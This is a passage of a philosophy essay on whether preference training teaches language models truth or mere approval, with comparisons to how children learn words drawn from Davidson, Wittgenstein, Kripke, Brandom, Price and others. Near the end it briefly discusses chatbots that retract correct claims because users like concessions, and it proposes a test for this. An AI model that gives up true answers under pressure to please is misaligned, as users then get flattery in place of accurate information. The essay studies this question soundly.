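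Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, defends Davidson but gives up this part of his argument. She separates two questions that he raised together. The first, about distance, is whether a creature is responding to the table or to the light at its eye. She does not think this is a real problem, since it is correct to say that a solitary animal responds to things around it. The second, about aspect, arises because a table is also a brown thing, a flat surface and a piece of wood, and someone who says "table" in front of it could be responding to any of these. Quine's invented word "gavagai", which a foreign speaker says as a rabbit runs by, raises the same question, since the cause might be the rabbit, its fur, its speed or its loveliness (Verheggen 2019, *Donald Davidson*).

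Verheggen argues that the speakers have to choose among these because the world does not determine the choice. To choose, they must be able to distinguish cases that really are the same from cases that only seem the same. They must therefore already have the idea of objective truth, which she thinks only people who talk to each other can have. Her example, which Ludwig quotes from a book she wrote with Robert Myers, is a woman who has always lived alone and picks blackberries from a certain bush. One day the woman comes to a bush with no berries. She may conclude that the berries have gone, or that she took a wrong turning and this is another bush. Whichever she concludes will seem right to her, and she has nothing else to correct her. If two people come to the bush and disagree, neither can settle the matter just by deciding.

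Verheggen adds that people who talk together settle what their words apply to, but they do not decide whether a word applies on a given occasion. This distinction bears directly on approval. Once two people have worked out what they mean by "blackberry", agreeing that there are blackberries on the bush does not make it true.

Ludwig replies that two people can disagree about a bush only if they already have thoughts about bushes and the idea of being wrong. In the example, the pair is described as having these, but the woman alone is not. If she has them too, she can find out that she was mistaken. She might recognise a rock beside the bush, or act on her conclusion and discover from the results that it was false.

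Ludwig then offers a more general argument. He imagines Robin, a physical copy of an ordinary person, who comes into existence on a desert island through a freak accident. Robin gathers food, seems disappointed by a bare bush and arranges rocks on the beach to spell "HELP". If such behaviour is not enough to settle what Robin is thinking, then some bizarre interpretation must fit it as well as the natural one does. If a second copy, Friday, appears on the other side of the island, a matching bizarre interpretation will fit Friday too. When the two meet and argue about blackberries, the bizarre interpretations should fit together just as the natural ones do. So Friday's company makes no difference to whether Robin's thoughts are settled. Ludwig thinks Davidson could keep almost everything he wanted by requiring only that a thinker be capable of talking with others.

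Davidson would have denied that Robin has thoughts, but his reason would not help Verheggen. In Davidson's similar case, lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact copy of him. He held that this "Swampman" would have no thoughts because it had never interacted with the things it seemed to talk about. But a castaway who grew up alone could have interacted with bushes for years, so this reason does not show that a thinker needs other people. Verheggen addressed Ludwig's doubts in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (2020). The argument about Robin and Friday still seems a serious obstacle to the claim that nobody could think without having talked to someone else. It does not affect the weaker claim that children in fact learn what words apply to by talking with people who are looking at the same things.

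### The charge of circularity

Davidson's argument also seems to assume what it sets out to explain. O'Madagain, drawing on earlier critics, argues that when two people notice each other's reactions to a table, each apparently has to judge that the other is thinking about the table. But someone who can judge this already understands what it is for a thought to be about something, so that understanding can't come from the exchange. The account of error has the same problem. Suppose a speaker has said "gavagai" a thousand times near rabbits and then says it when there are none. A listener who concludes that the speaker has a false belief must already know what a false belief is.

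Verheggen accepts that the account is circular but denies that this ruins it. Davidson claims that meaning, the idea of truth and conversation emerge together, and that none of them could exist without the others. He never meant to build meaning out of things that have none. Such a claim can be true and informative even if it doesn't explain how to produce meaning from something simpler. Davidson thought that nobody had the vocabulary to describe a half-formed mind. If a mouse had the right vocal cords, he says, someone could train it to say "cheese", but the word would have no meaning when the mouse said it. He adds that infants utter their first words in just this way, and would never learn to talk if they didn't.

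This defence limits how either side can use the theory. Davidson gives necessary conditions for words to have meaning, but he does not give sufficient ones. Finding something like a triangle in a model's training therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's words have meaning. The comparison with the mouse is also awkward for the tu quoque reply, which assumes that a small girl's "fox" is about foxes. If Davidson is right about infants, her earliest uses of the word were not yet about anything, even though they earned approval.

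Research on children gives Davidson's general view some support. O'Madagain reports that children understand that something that looks like a rock may really be a sponge only once they can form sentences such as "Sally believes that …". Deaf children whose parents do not sign develop this understanding later, which suggests that language contributes to it. These findings fit the claim that people get the idea of error from conversation, but they do not show that younger children have no beliefs. That conclusion depends on Davidson's principle that nobody can believe anything without the concept of belief, and many people will find it easier to give up the principle than to deny that a two-year-old thinks there is milk in the cup.

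### Whether the word could be about approval

In the table example, the triangle gives some reason to think that the child's word "table" is about tables and not about what pleases the adult, even though the adult's pleasure accompanies the word as regularly as tables do. On any one occasion, the pleasure comes after the word, so it can't have prompted it. Earlier rewards help to explain why the child has the habit, but not why the child says "table" in the kitchen and not in the bath. The adult is also responding to both the table and the child, and is pleased because the word fits the table. The line from the adult therefore leads to the table, and the adult's pleasure belongs to the side of the triangle that joins the two people.

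A more careful version of the suggestion is that the child's word is about whatever adults would approve of calling "table". This is harder to exclude because, in an ordinary home, it picks out exactly the same things as "table" does, which is the aspect problem again. Davidson could answer that neither the child nor the adult sorts things by what adults would approve of. The adult sorts tables by looking at them, and if the child does the same, the lines from both speakers meet at tables.

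But the answer depends on what the child responds to. Suppose a boy learned to say "table" whenever his mother raised her eyebrows in a certain way, and she did this only near tables. She might believe for months that he knew the word. But he would be responding to her face while she responded to the table, so their lines would not meet at the table. On Davidson's account, the boy would not have learned the word, however much praise he had received. Experiments are needed to find out whether children rely on an adult's face or on the thing itself.

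The triangle can help when approval is mistaken, as in the case of the girl who sees a fox at dusk and whose father says "No, dog". They disagree because they are both looking at the same animal, and either of them could check it by going closer or waiting for it to come into the light. In Verheggen's terms, the family's habits help to settle what "fox" applies to, but the father's verdict does not settle whether this animal is a fox.

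Still, what people accept over many occasions can help to fix a word's meaning. If every adult in the country always approved of "dog" for foxes, "dog" would be a word for both animals, and a child who used it for a fox would be right. But it does not follow that people's acceptance of a particular statement makes it true.

### Davidson on computers

Davidson applied these ideas to computers in an essay on the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Davidson simplified it to one interrogator and one machine, and asked whether the interrogator could find out that the machine was thinking. He supposed that the machine answered in good English and seemed to know about the world. Such answers could not be an accident, so they must depend on somebody's knowledge, but it might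 be the programmer's. A programmer who knows about dogs could give the machine rules that connect "dog" with other words, and the machine could follow the rules without meaning anything.

Davidson objected that Turing's test shows the interrogator too little of the machine's outward behaviour, whereas critics often complain that the test considers only outward behaviour. The interrogator reads the machine's words but never sees what in the world prompts them, and so can't match the words with things. Davidson therefore wanted the interrogator to watch the machine respond to objects that both of them could observe. For this, the machine would need some sort of body and would have to notice many of the things that people notice.

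To mean anything by its words, a machine would also need the right history. Davidson imagines someone who has met only "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. On meeting a real dog, this person says "That's a dog" and is mistaken, because the word as this person uses it applies to cogs. A computer with a camera and a suitable program might say "That's a dog" at all the right moments without ever having encountered a dog, and Davidson saw no reason to think it would mean anything. He did not rule out thinking machines, and thought silicon might serve as well as nerve cells, as long as the machine had learned from its own dealings with the world.

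In a companion essay, he argued that a creature can't have one belief without having a great many. A computer may report that an Alitalia flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesday mornings, but it does not know this if it has no idea what a flight is or where Turin is. That was a fair point about the computers of his time, but it has much less force against current language models, which can answer detailed questions about aircraft, Italy and the days of the week. These models also learned how words are connected from text, without a programmer writing the connections down. But more text does not meet Davidson's demand for shared objects.

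### Ratings without a shared object

Suppose a rater compares two answers from a model trained only on text and prefers the one that names Warsaw as the capital of Poland. The rater is reasonably well connected to the object, which is one side of the triangle. Even a rater who has only heard of Warsaw has learned plenty of other words in the presence of things.

The triangle also has a side between the rater and the model, though it is weaker than the one between a parent and a child. The rater reacts to the model's answer, and training passes this reaction on to the model. But in the usual form of RLHF, the reward model does most of the scoring, so no person reads most of the answers that training rewards. Even a rater who reads an answer can't watch the model respond to Warsaw itself, as a parent can watch a child respond to a table.

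The remaining side, from the model to the object, is the doubtful one. A string of text prompts the model to produce "Warsaw", and the rater reads the same string. If we extend lines outwards from the model and the rater, as Davidson does from the child and the adult, they first meet at the text. The rater understands the text as being about a city, but that doesn't show that the model does. The imaginary play scenes of Xu and colleagues were an even clearer case, since there were no toys for either the small model or Gemini to respond to.

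A defender of the parity view can use Ludwig's television example against this argument. The nearest common cause of the viewers' responses is the screen, or the light in front of it, yet the viewers are talking about a distant event. Perhaps text is like the screen. Warsaw helped cause both the writing that shaped the model and the rater's beliefs, so the model and the rater have the city as a common cause, though a distant one.

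Verheggen suggests that a follower of Davidson would reply that a speaker need not have triangulated on everything she has a word for, but her use of words must trace back, directly or indirectly, to occasions when she did triangulate on something. The viewers can talk about a distant fire because they have seen fires with other people who called them "fire". A model trained on text has had no such occasions, so all its words are like Putnam's "elm" and none are like his "tree". A model that also learns from images, or by acting on things, may be better placed.

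The defender could answer that the people who wrote the text did the triangulating and the model inherits the results. Davidson would not have accepted this, since he required each thinker to have its own history with things and with other people. But Ludwig attacks this requirement where it is hardest to justify. If Robin can think without ever having met Friday, a thinker need not have triangulated with anyone, and the lack of shared objects in preference training does not by itself prove that a model's words are meaningless.

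Davidson's account therefore supports the parity view on an important point, that children depend on other people's responses for the meaning of their words. So a critic can't dismiss ratings merely because they are other people's responses. But the account also supports the critic, because those responses help to give a word its object only when the learner and the other person are both responding to that object. A critic can accept this second point without agreeing with Davidson that dogs have no beliefs or that solitary creatures have no thoughts. But if a learner gains something other than a conversation about the object by responding to it, the critic has to explain what that is.

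## Accounts on which the norm of truth comes from social practice

A father who looks at a fox and says "No, dog" is wrong, even if the whole family agrees with him. He is wrong by the norm of truth, under which a sincere and well-supported claim is still wrong if things are not as the speaker says. Davidson used triangulation to explain how a child gets the idea of error. Other philosophers look for the norm of truth in a wider social practice, including how people use words, question one another's claims and give reasons for them.

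Approval and disapproval are part of that practice, so these accounts may help the tu quoque reply. But such an account might also equate truth with approval, and then the father would be right whenever enough people agreed with him.

### Agreement in language and agreement in opinions

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a teacher who gets a pupil to continue a pattern by demonstrating it, letting the pupil copy it, and guiding the pupil with signs of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. So he thinks approval is part of how people learn rules, including rules for using words. But he does not think training explains what following a rule consists in, and here too the cause of a response is separate from what makes it correct. Past training may explain how someone came to turn left at a signpost, but a person goes by a signpost only where people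 have an established custom of using signposts.

A custom makes it possible to distinguish following a rule from merely thinking one is following it. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. The diarist has only an impression that today's sensation is the same as last week's. Whatever seems right to the diarist will therefore be right, so the word "right" has no use here. Comparing one memory with another doesn't help if nothing independent could show that either is correct. Wittgenstein likens this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

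The newspaper example also shows why counting approvals is a poor test of truth. If Poland had moved its capital to Kraków, fifty raters might still prefer the answer "Warsaw" because they all learned the capital from the same outdated atlas. Their votes don't depend on the model, so they can correct it when it names Vienna. But the votes all depend on one atlas, so the fiftieth vote adds no more evidence than a fiftieth copy of the same newspaper would.

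Wittgenstein denies that agreement decides what is true, even if other people's agreement gives "right" its use. He raises this objection himself and replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He describes this as agreement not "in opinions but in form of life", meaning the shared activities and reactions that make speech intelligible. The father and daughter in the garden need this kind of agreement to disagree. If they did not both use "fox" for the same kind of animal, "fox" and "dog" would not contradict each other.

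He then complicates this by adding that people must also agree in many of their judgements, and he compares this to measurement. Choosing a method of measuring is different from stating the length of a particular table, but what people call measuring depends partly on getting fairly constant results. If everyone who measured a table got a wildly different length, there would be no practice of measuring in which one of the results could be wrong. Similarly, people who share the word "fox" have to agree about most foxes in good light, but that doesn't mean their agreement settles what is standing by the hedge at dusk.

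Wittgenstein does not say how many judgements a community could get wrong before we should say that it uses the word differently, and there may be no sharp line. On this account, a large body of ratings used in preference training could help teach a model how people use "capital" and also teach it the wrong capital of Poland.

### Speaking as the community does

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a puzzle from these passages. A woman has never added numbers as large as 57. When somebody asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

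x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier sums fit both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. Kripke argues that nothing about the woman by herself, neither her past answers nor anything in her mind, settles which function she meant. His solution, as Davidson summarises it, is that other people judge that she means addition if she gives the answers they would give in enough cases. A teacher uses the same test to judge whether a child has learned to add.

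This solution brings meaning very close to approval. The teacher compares the child's answers with the teacher's own inclinations, much as a rater does with a model's answers. A model that agreed with raters often enough would apparently also count as meaning something by its words. A critic could not object that the model lacks some further internal fact, because on Kripke's argument no such fact exists for the child either.

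Kripke warned against reading him as defining the correct sum as the answer that nearly everyone would give. On his account, the community's agreement governs when people may say that someone means addition, but it does not make 125 the sum of 68 and 57. He therefore distinguishes truth from approval, but he says little about what makes them different. If everyone were inclined to make the same slip in a long calculation, and nobody would ever retract it, it is hard to see what in his account would make the answer wrong.

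Davidson, who was unsure whether Kripke or Wittgenstein held this view, attacks the requirement that speakers speak alike. He argues that addition is a misleading model for ordinary talk, because adding follows a procedure that people can describe and teach, and ordinary talk mostly doesn't. People also understand those who speak differently. Davidson's mother kept a record of the language he spoke when he was three. Nobody else in the family spoke it, and probably nobody else anywhere did, yet by her account they understood each other. People who can't write French often answer French letters in English. He concludes that communication requires only that each speaker intentionally speak in a way the other can interpret.

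Since Davidson can't describe mistakes in speech as departures from what others say, he describes them as failures to be understood as the speaker intended. Talking as one's listeners do is usually the best way to be understood, which explains why conformity can look like the standard. But if a child says "foots" and the mother understands, the child has already succeeded in meaning feet. Her correction teaches the child to speak as other people do.

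This is a problem for the parity view, because ratings can reward a learner for matching other people's words whether or not it intends anyone to understand. Children might also fail to meet the standard, depending on how much the intention involves. Davidson borrows the idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker intends to affect a hearer partly by getting the hearer to recognize that intention. Leighton notes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates well, but probably doesn't intend anything so elaborate. A critic who uses this standard to exclude chatbots will also exclude the two-year-old. A simpler standard, such as wanting the cookie and trying to get someone to hand it over, would include the child, but the critic must then explain what a model does instead.

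### Claims as commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom starts with claims instead of single words. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, he holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others may ask one to justify. Someone who says "The swatch is red" is also committed to its being coloured, and can't then be entitled to say that it is green. Speakers can show that they were entitled to a claim by giving good reasons for it. They keep track of their own and each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game. A parrot that makes the sound "The swatch is red" has asserted nothing, because it doesn't grasp what else the claim would commit it to.

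An account that derives the norm of truth from social practice can't assume that norm at the start. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, finds that Brandom's approach and an older one associated with C. S. Peirce both meet this requirement, since neither has to begin with a notion of what makes an assertion correct. On the Peircean approach, someone who asserts something accepts liability for it. Shapiro thinks Brandom's version is easier to defend.

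Brandom's account still has to explain truth, because people assess whether a claim is true as well as whether the speaker was entitled to make it. The father may have been entitled to say "dog", since the light was poor and the neighbour's dog often gets into the garden, but what he said was false. Many philosophers have tried to connect the two by defining a true claim as one that an ideally informed person would be entitled to make. Brandom considers this hopeless, because he thinks any description of the ideal either relies on the notion of truth or is trivial.

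His argument also blocks a defence of preference training on which the standard for a model's words is what ideal raters would approve, so that the mistakes of actual raters don't matter. An ideal rater would presumably have no false beliefs about the subject, and that description already uses the notion of truth.

Brandom's own route goes through incompatibility. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green". Let Inc(p) be the set of all claims that are incompatible with p. One can then define entailment:

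p entails q if every claim in Inc(q) is also in Inc(p)

For example, anything that rules out the swatch's being coloured also rules out its being red, so "red" entails "coloured". Two sentences with the same content must have the same set of incompatible claims. This gives a test for whether a claim about the world is really a claim about what people think. Take the following pair:

p: There is a fox in the garden.
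C: Everyone is committed to there being a fox in the garden.

"The father is not committed to there being a fox in the garden" is incompatible with C but compatible with p, because a fox can be in the garden whatever the father thinks. "Every fox in the country died last year" is incompatible with p but compatible with C, because everyone might be mistaken. Since each of p and C is incompatible with a claim that the other is compatible with, neither entails the other. The same reasoning works if C is "Everyone approves of saying that there is a fox in the garden". Even if commitments are social statuses that depend on people's attitudes, the claim a person is committed to need not be about anyone's attitudes.

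Some doubt that this secures enough objectivity. In *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, Wright (2010) asks whether someone who starts from what speakers may assert can arrive at contents that don't describe the speakers' own situation or attitudes. What a person may assert depends on what that person knows, but the content asserted usually doesn't. *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom's reply to Jürgen Habermas, reports that Habermas had a similar doubt.

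One reason to doubt the argument is that it takes the incompatibilities from the practice itself. People treat the death of every fox as ruling out a fox in the garden, which allows that everyone could be mistaken. This refutes the suggestion that "There is a fox" means "Everyone approves of saying so", but it does not explain what makes people mistaken about the animal by the hedge.

Perception supplies part of the missing explanation. Someone who looks at a swatch and says "red" doesn't infer this from another claim. For Brandom, the word's content depends partly on when people properly make such reports and partly on what follows from applying it. He rejects hyperinferentialism, his name for the view that relations between sentences are enough by themselves, except perhaps for some abstract mathematical concepts. A model trained only on text gets the relations between sentences but not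 the perception. If Brandom is right, the case that it means something should be stronger for "prime number" than for "red", unless it can rely on other people's perception, as most people rely on chemists for "uranium".

### Speakers who let disagreements pass

In "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), the philosopher Huw Price asks what people would lose if they had no norm of truth. He distinguishes three norms for assertion, each of which gives other people some reason to criticise a speaker who breaks it:

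- Sincerity: it is incorrect to assert p if one does not believe p.
- Justification: it is incorrect to assert p if one lacks adequate grounds for believing p.
- Truth: it is incorrect to assert p if p is not the case.

Price imagines speakers called Mo'ans, after "merely opinionated assertion", who use sentences to express their opinions and have norms of sincerity and justification but no norm of truth. They criticise one another for lying and for carelessness. But if one says that there is a fox and another says that there isn't, and both are sincere and have good grounds, neither sees anything to criticise. They treat the difference the way people treat one person liking coffee and another preferring tea. If a Mo'an father and daughter called the same animal "dog" and "fox", they would not try to settle which it was.

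The norm of truth gives people who disagree a reason to try to settle the matter. Each takes the other to be wrong simply because they disagree, so they argue or go and check. This is the friction in Price's title, and he calls it convenient because a community benefits when its members try to resolve their differences instead of ignoring them.

Price (2026) recalls presenting the original version of the paper at a 1999 workshop with the philosopher Richard Rorty. Knowles (2026) explains that Rorty thought trying to reduce truth to justification or usefulness was futile, but also denied that truth is a norm or goal of inquiry. Rorty argued that trying to believe what is true is no different in practice from trying to believe what is justified. Price answers with the Mo'ans, who do everything Rorty requires but whose conversations still go differently from ours.

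Price comes closer than Brandom to basing truth on approval, since his account relies heavily on people's disapproval of those who disagree with them. But people who apply the norm of truth disapprove of a claim because they think things are otherwise, and this shows in what they do when they learn they were mistaken. If the father sees the animal again in daylight, he can tell his daughter that she was right the night before. He would not say that "fox" became correct when he changed his mind. A Mo'an father could also change his opinion, but he would have no reason to regard his earlier remark as incorrect, since it was sincere and well supported.

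This weakens an inference that the approval-versus-truth objection depends on. The critic infers that a rating enforces agreement with the rater, because the facts affect it only through what the rater believes. But people always have to rely on their own beliefs when they apply the norm of truth to someone else's claim. A rater who preferred "Warsaw" and then heard that the capital had moved would probably admit that the rating was wrong, which suggests that the rater was trying to reward the true answer.

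The model, however, receives the rating but not the rater's admission that it was wrong. Unless somebody changes the recorded comparison, it still favours "Warsaw" after the rater has learned better. New ratings might eventually reverse the effect, but nothing in them would mark the earlier ones as mistakes. The girl can hear her father say that he was wrong, which gives her evidence that his approval and the truth are different things, even though she learned the word from him.

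Price explains why people treat a disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, but his three norms don't determine who is wrong. People can argue just as fiercely about horoscopes as about foxes. Price has since connected his exchanges with Rorty to Davidson's triangle, which includes the object as well as the two speakers.

### Being rated and taking part

These philosophers all hold that other people's responses help set the standard by which a claim can be wrong. None of them holds that approval makes a claim true, although Kripke doesn't explain the difference between truth and approval well. Their accounts strengthen the defensive form of the tu quoque reply, because a critic can't conclude that a standard must be one of approval just because it reaches a learner through other people's verdicts.

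But Brandom and Price describe people who respond to one another, and preference training does not fit that description. Someone who takes part in the practice of making claims does at least the following:

- challenges claims that seem wrong
- gives reasons for claims that others question
- withdraws claims that turn out to be indefensible
- holds other people to what they have said

The girl might tell her father that the neighbour's dog has no bushy tail, which is both a challenge and a reason. If the animal barked, she might take back "fox". If her father agreed about the tail but kept calling the animal a dog, she might remind him of what he had just said. Experiments can show how early in life children do these things.

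A model in preference training has no comparable role. If the rater prefers answer A to answer B, the model can't ask why, offer evidence for B or point out that the rater preferred the opposite answer yesterday. In Brandom's terms, the rater keeps score on the model, but the procedure gives the model no way to do the same.

A defender of the parity view can reply that children begin in the same position as trained models. A baby who says something like "dog" gets a smile but could not give a reason for saying it. Parents treat such sounds as claims long before the baby can defend them, and the baby gradually becomes able to make real claims. Being rated could therefore be a stage on the way to taking part in the practice. This seems a good reply, because otherwise nobody could ever join.

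It also means the defender has to show more than a similarity between a baby's first words and preference training if only the baby goes on to take part in the practice. But raters might favour answers that give reasons and admit mistakes, so that training with one-way feedback produces a model that can hold a two-way conversation. Whether it does depends on how the trained chatbot behaves with its users, and perhaps on more than its behaviour.

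### Whether chatbots take part

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Wittgenstein and Brandom to argue that chatbots do not take part in the social practice behind the norm of truth. People read a chatbot's output, interpret it and act on it, which is communication of a sort, but only people assess its claims. Three conditions define this asymmetry: only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens when someone acts on it, and the output has significance only if people take it up.

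In Fenoglio's view, RLHF does not change this. It turns some of the ways people assess outputs into a training signal, but it does not make the model a scorekeeper. A more capable model would be no closer to taking part, because the test is "not behavioral but positional". To undertake a commitment, a speaker must have a position in a practice that exposes the speaker to challenges and penalties from others and to the consequences of losing an entitlement. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

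Leighton reaches the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. When a chatbot answers that Paris is the capital of France, users can infer that Paris is in France and that Lyon is not the capital, and the chatbot adjusts its answer if they correct it. Leighton concludes that chatbots already take part in linguistic practice because they are responsive to its norms, in that they track what has been said, adjust to it and repair misunderstandings. On this account, they still do not own the norms, which would mean treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

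Everyday use supports the claim about responsiveness. A current chatbot will usually correct a user who says that Lyon is the capital of France, and give a reason. It can point out that the user's latest message contradicts an earlier one, and it can withdraw a claim after the user finds a mistake in it. All of these are on the list of what participants do. Brandom excludes the parrot because it can't go on from "The swatch is red" to "It is coloured" and "It isn't green". A chatbot does this easily, so his reason doesn't exclude it. Fenoglio therefore has to rely on accountability.

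Accountability is an awkward test for the critic because small children would have trouble passing it. If a three-year-old says that the stove is off and a visitor burns a hand on it, people blame the visitor for relying on the child, or the parents for leaving the stove on. Nobody holds the child fully responsible, but the child has still said something false. Fenoglio could answer that adults give children a limited position and extend it as they grow. They scold a child for fibbing and stop believing one who does it often, and the child has to live with the result. This is plausible, but it makes participation a matter of degree and makes it depend partly on whom the community chooses to treat as a participant, which brings other people's acceptance back into the account.

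Wittgenstein's example of giving money to oneself better shows what a chatbot may lack. A person's right hand can put money into the left hand. The right hand can even write a deed of gift and the left hand a receipt, but the practical consequences would not be those of a gift. A chatbot's "I was wrong about that" often has the consequences of withdrawing a claim within the conversation, since later answers take the correction into account. But the exchange does not normally change the model's weights, so another user may get the original mistake an hour later. If users stop trusting the chatbot about chemistry, the company that sells it loses business, but it is unclear what the model itself loses. A memory that lasts from one conversation to the next would remove some of this difference, though it would change the system's abilities as well as its position.

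The reason for a withdrawal matters too. A participant gives up a claim because somebody has shown that it is false or unsupported. A chatbot might write "You're right, I was wrong" for that reason, or because users tend to like concessions. One could test this by challenging a true answer with a bad argument and a false answer with a good one, to see whether the chatbot responds differently. Fenoglio would not accept success as proof of taking part, because the test is behavioural. Failure would still count against Leighton's claim that the chatbot is responsive to the norms of the practice, because the chatbot would be responding only to pressure.

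Fenoglio's argument is weakest in cases that involve no people. Fenoglio discusses a 2025 experiment in which Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that shared conventions emerged among language models interacting with one another. Fenoglio denies that these conventions are norms until people take them up, citing Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as correct. But several models that correct one another are not an isolated system, and Kripke's argument applies equally to an isolated person. Fenoglio still needs to explain why only human responses can establish a norm. One could say that people respond to things as well as to each other's words, but Fenoglio declines to rest the case on a machine's lack of a body or of contact with the physical world.

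Even if Fenoglio is right, the conclusion of the approval-versus-truth objection doesn't follow. On this account people can still judge a chatbot's answer to be wrong by applying their own standards, which include truth. If the model said "Warsaw" after the capital had moved, the answer would be false, but the model would have made no mistake, because it had undertaken no commitment. Its words would be true or false in roughly the way the words in an old atlas are, through the people who read them. A defender of the parity view can't be satisfied with this, because the girl in the garden doesn't need a reader to make her claim for her.

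## The view that perception and practical success set children apart

The asymmetry view holds that perception and practical success give children checks on their words that feedback-trained models lack. The girl in the garden is looking at the fox while her father calls it a dog, and if she strokes it, whether it bites her depends on the animal and not on what he called it. If this view is right, approval was only one of the things that trained her words, and critics of preference training have the relevant difference between the girl and a model that the tu quoque reply challenged them to find.

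### What a child sees before anyone names it

Long before a child says "dog", it has watched dogs run and bark. It can follow a dog with its eyes and recognise it when it comes back. When an adult says "Yes, dog", the approval attaches a word to something the child had already singled out. The child also goes on seeing dogs when no adult is there to approve. So approval selects among groupings that the child's own senses supply.

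The approval-versus-truth objection relies on the claim that the facts affect a rating only through what the rater believes. The same is true of the father's correction, but the girl has more to go on than the correction. If S is the state of her visual system, then:

P(S | father's belief, animal) ≠ P(S | father's belief)

A child's father may believe that an animal is a dog whether it is a fox or the neighbour's dog, but the two look different to the child. The animal therefore affects her independently of his opinion. Ratings give a model information about the world only through the raters' opinions. Pretraining text reaches the model independently of the raters, but other people's beliefs shaped that text too.

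When the girl sees the animal, it causes her mental state, but causation alone does not explain how she could be wrong about it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her mental state represents whatever causes it, it represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. Something other than causation must set the standard of correctness, and practical success is the obvious candidate.

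### Beliefs that make actions succeed

A belief's truth condition is how things have to be for the belief to be true. According to success semantics, it is whatever would make actions based on the belief succeed. The theory grew out of a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. In a sense, the chicken believes that these caterpillars are poisonous. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous and wastes food if they aren't, and Ramsey suggested that this might be all that connects the chicken's behaviour to poison. The chicken's caution can be right without anyone approving of it.

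J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, discusses Whyte's principle, which one can put as follows:

A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that when the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

Suppose a girl believes that an animal by the hedge is a dog. If she wants to stroke a dog, she walks over to it. If she wants to play with a dog, she throws it a stick, and if she wants to avoid dogs, she goes indoors. All three actions achieve what she wants if the animal is a dog. The range of desires matters because if she only ever stroked dogs, "friendly animal" would fit her belief just as well.

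A child may also want approval. If she says "dog" to please her father, she succeeds when he thinks the animal is a dog, whatever it really is. Whyte could say that she is acting on a different belief, about what her father thinks. On this theory, a child can therefore know both that the animal is a fox and that her father thinks it is a dog. A learner who wanted nothing but approval would need only the belief about the father.

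Success semantics also has to explain what fulfils a desire. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out that a desire can end without being fulfilled, as when a glass of sour milk ends a desire for food. The milk won't encourage the drinker to do the same next time, so one might say that a desire is for whatever ends it in a way that encourages repetition. Another version of the account makes the fulfilment of desires depend on the truth of beliefs. This risks circularity, because Whyte explains the truth of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires.

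Actions usually depend on several beliefs at once, so a failure does not show which of them was false. If the girl strokes the "dog" and it bites her, she may conclude that it was a fox or that some dogs bite. The philosopher Simon Blackburn raises this objection to success semantics. The usual reply compares finding a belief's truth condition to solving simultaneous equations. In Nanay's example, the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard guides many actions, each time combined with different beliefs. Its truth condition is the same contribution it makes to the success of all these actions. The girl can likewise learn more by watching whether the animal answers to a name or goes home with the neighbour.

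Even a complete set of true beliefs can't guarantee success. Someone may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen, yet fail to get them because the cupboard door is locked. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way, which is false when the door is locked. Nanay argues that this answer fails on either reading of the extra belief. If it is whatever a person must think to be willing to try, it doesn't guarantee success, because people often try things that they expect may fail. If it is defined as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

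Nanay therefore returns to something closer to Ramsey's chicken. He applies the theory only to states that immediately guide an action, which he calls pragmatic representations, and requires only that correct ones make success more likely. He introduces them with the example of goggles that shift everything the wearer sees to one side. People who practise throwing a ball in these goggles miss at first, then learn to hit the target, even if nobody tells them how far off they were. They are clearly learning from the world without approval, but they are learning how to aim rather than how to use a word.

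Ramsey set the chicken's kind of belief aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words. He thought the effects of those beliefs mattered, and he asked why anyone should want to believe truly except that the results are more often satisfactory. But "more often satisfactory" is a much weaker link than "useful if and only if". An asymmetry view about words needs a connection between the child's successful handling of things and what the child says about them, and the more defensible form of success semantics does not provide one.

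The theory does not need an elaborate notion of truth. Ramsey thought that calling a statement true adds nothing to it, a position philosophers now call deflationism. Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, addresses the objection that deflationists can't explain why true beliefs lead to success. The standard deflationist reply is to give each explanation without the word "true". For example, a fisherman sets his traps in the bay because he believes there are lobsters there, and he catches some because there are lobsters there. Whether or not this reply works, his catch depends on the lobsters and not on other people's opinions about them, which is what the asymmetry view requires.

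### How use and learning give a state its content

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both explain content by selected function, but Dretske begins with what a state indicates and Millikan with how it is used. For Dretske, a state indicates dogs only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability that a dog is present when the state occurs is 1. Indication can't be wrong, since a state that occurs without a dog does not indicate one. But a state can have the function of indicating dogs and fail to perform it, as a damaged heart can fail to pump blood. Dretske thought learning by reward could give a state such a function.

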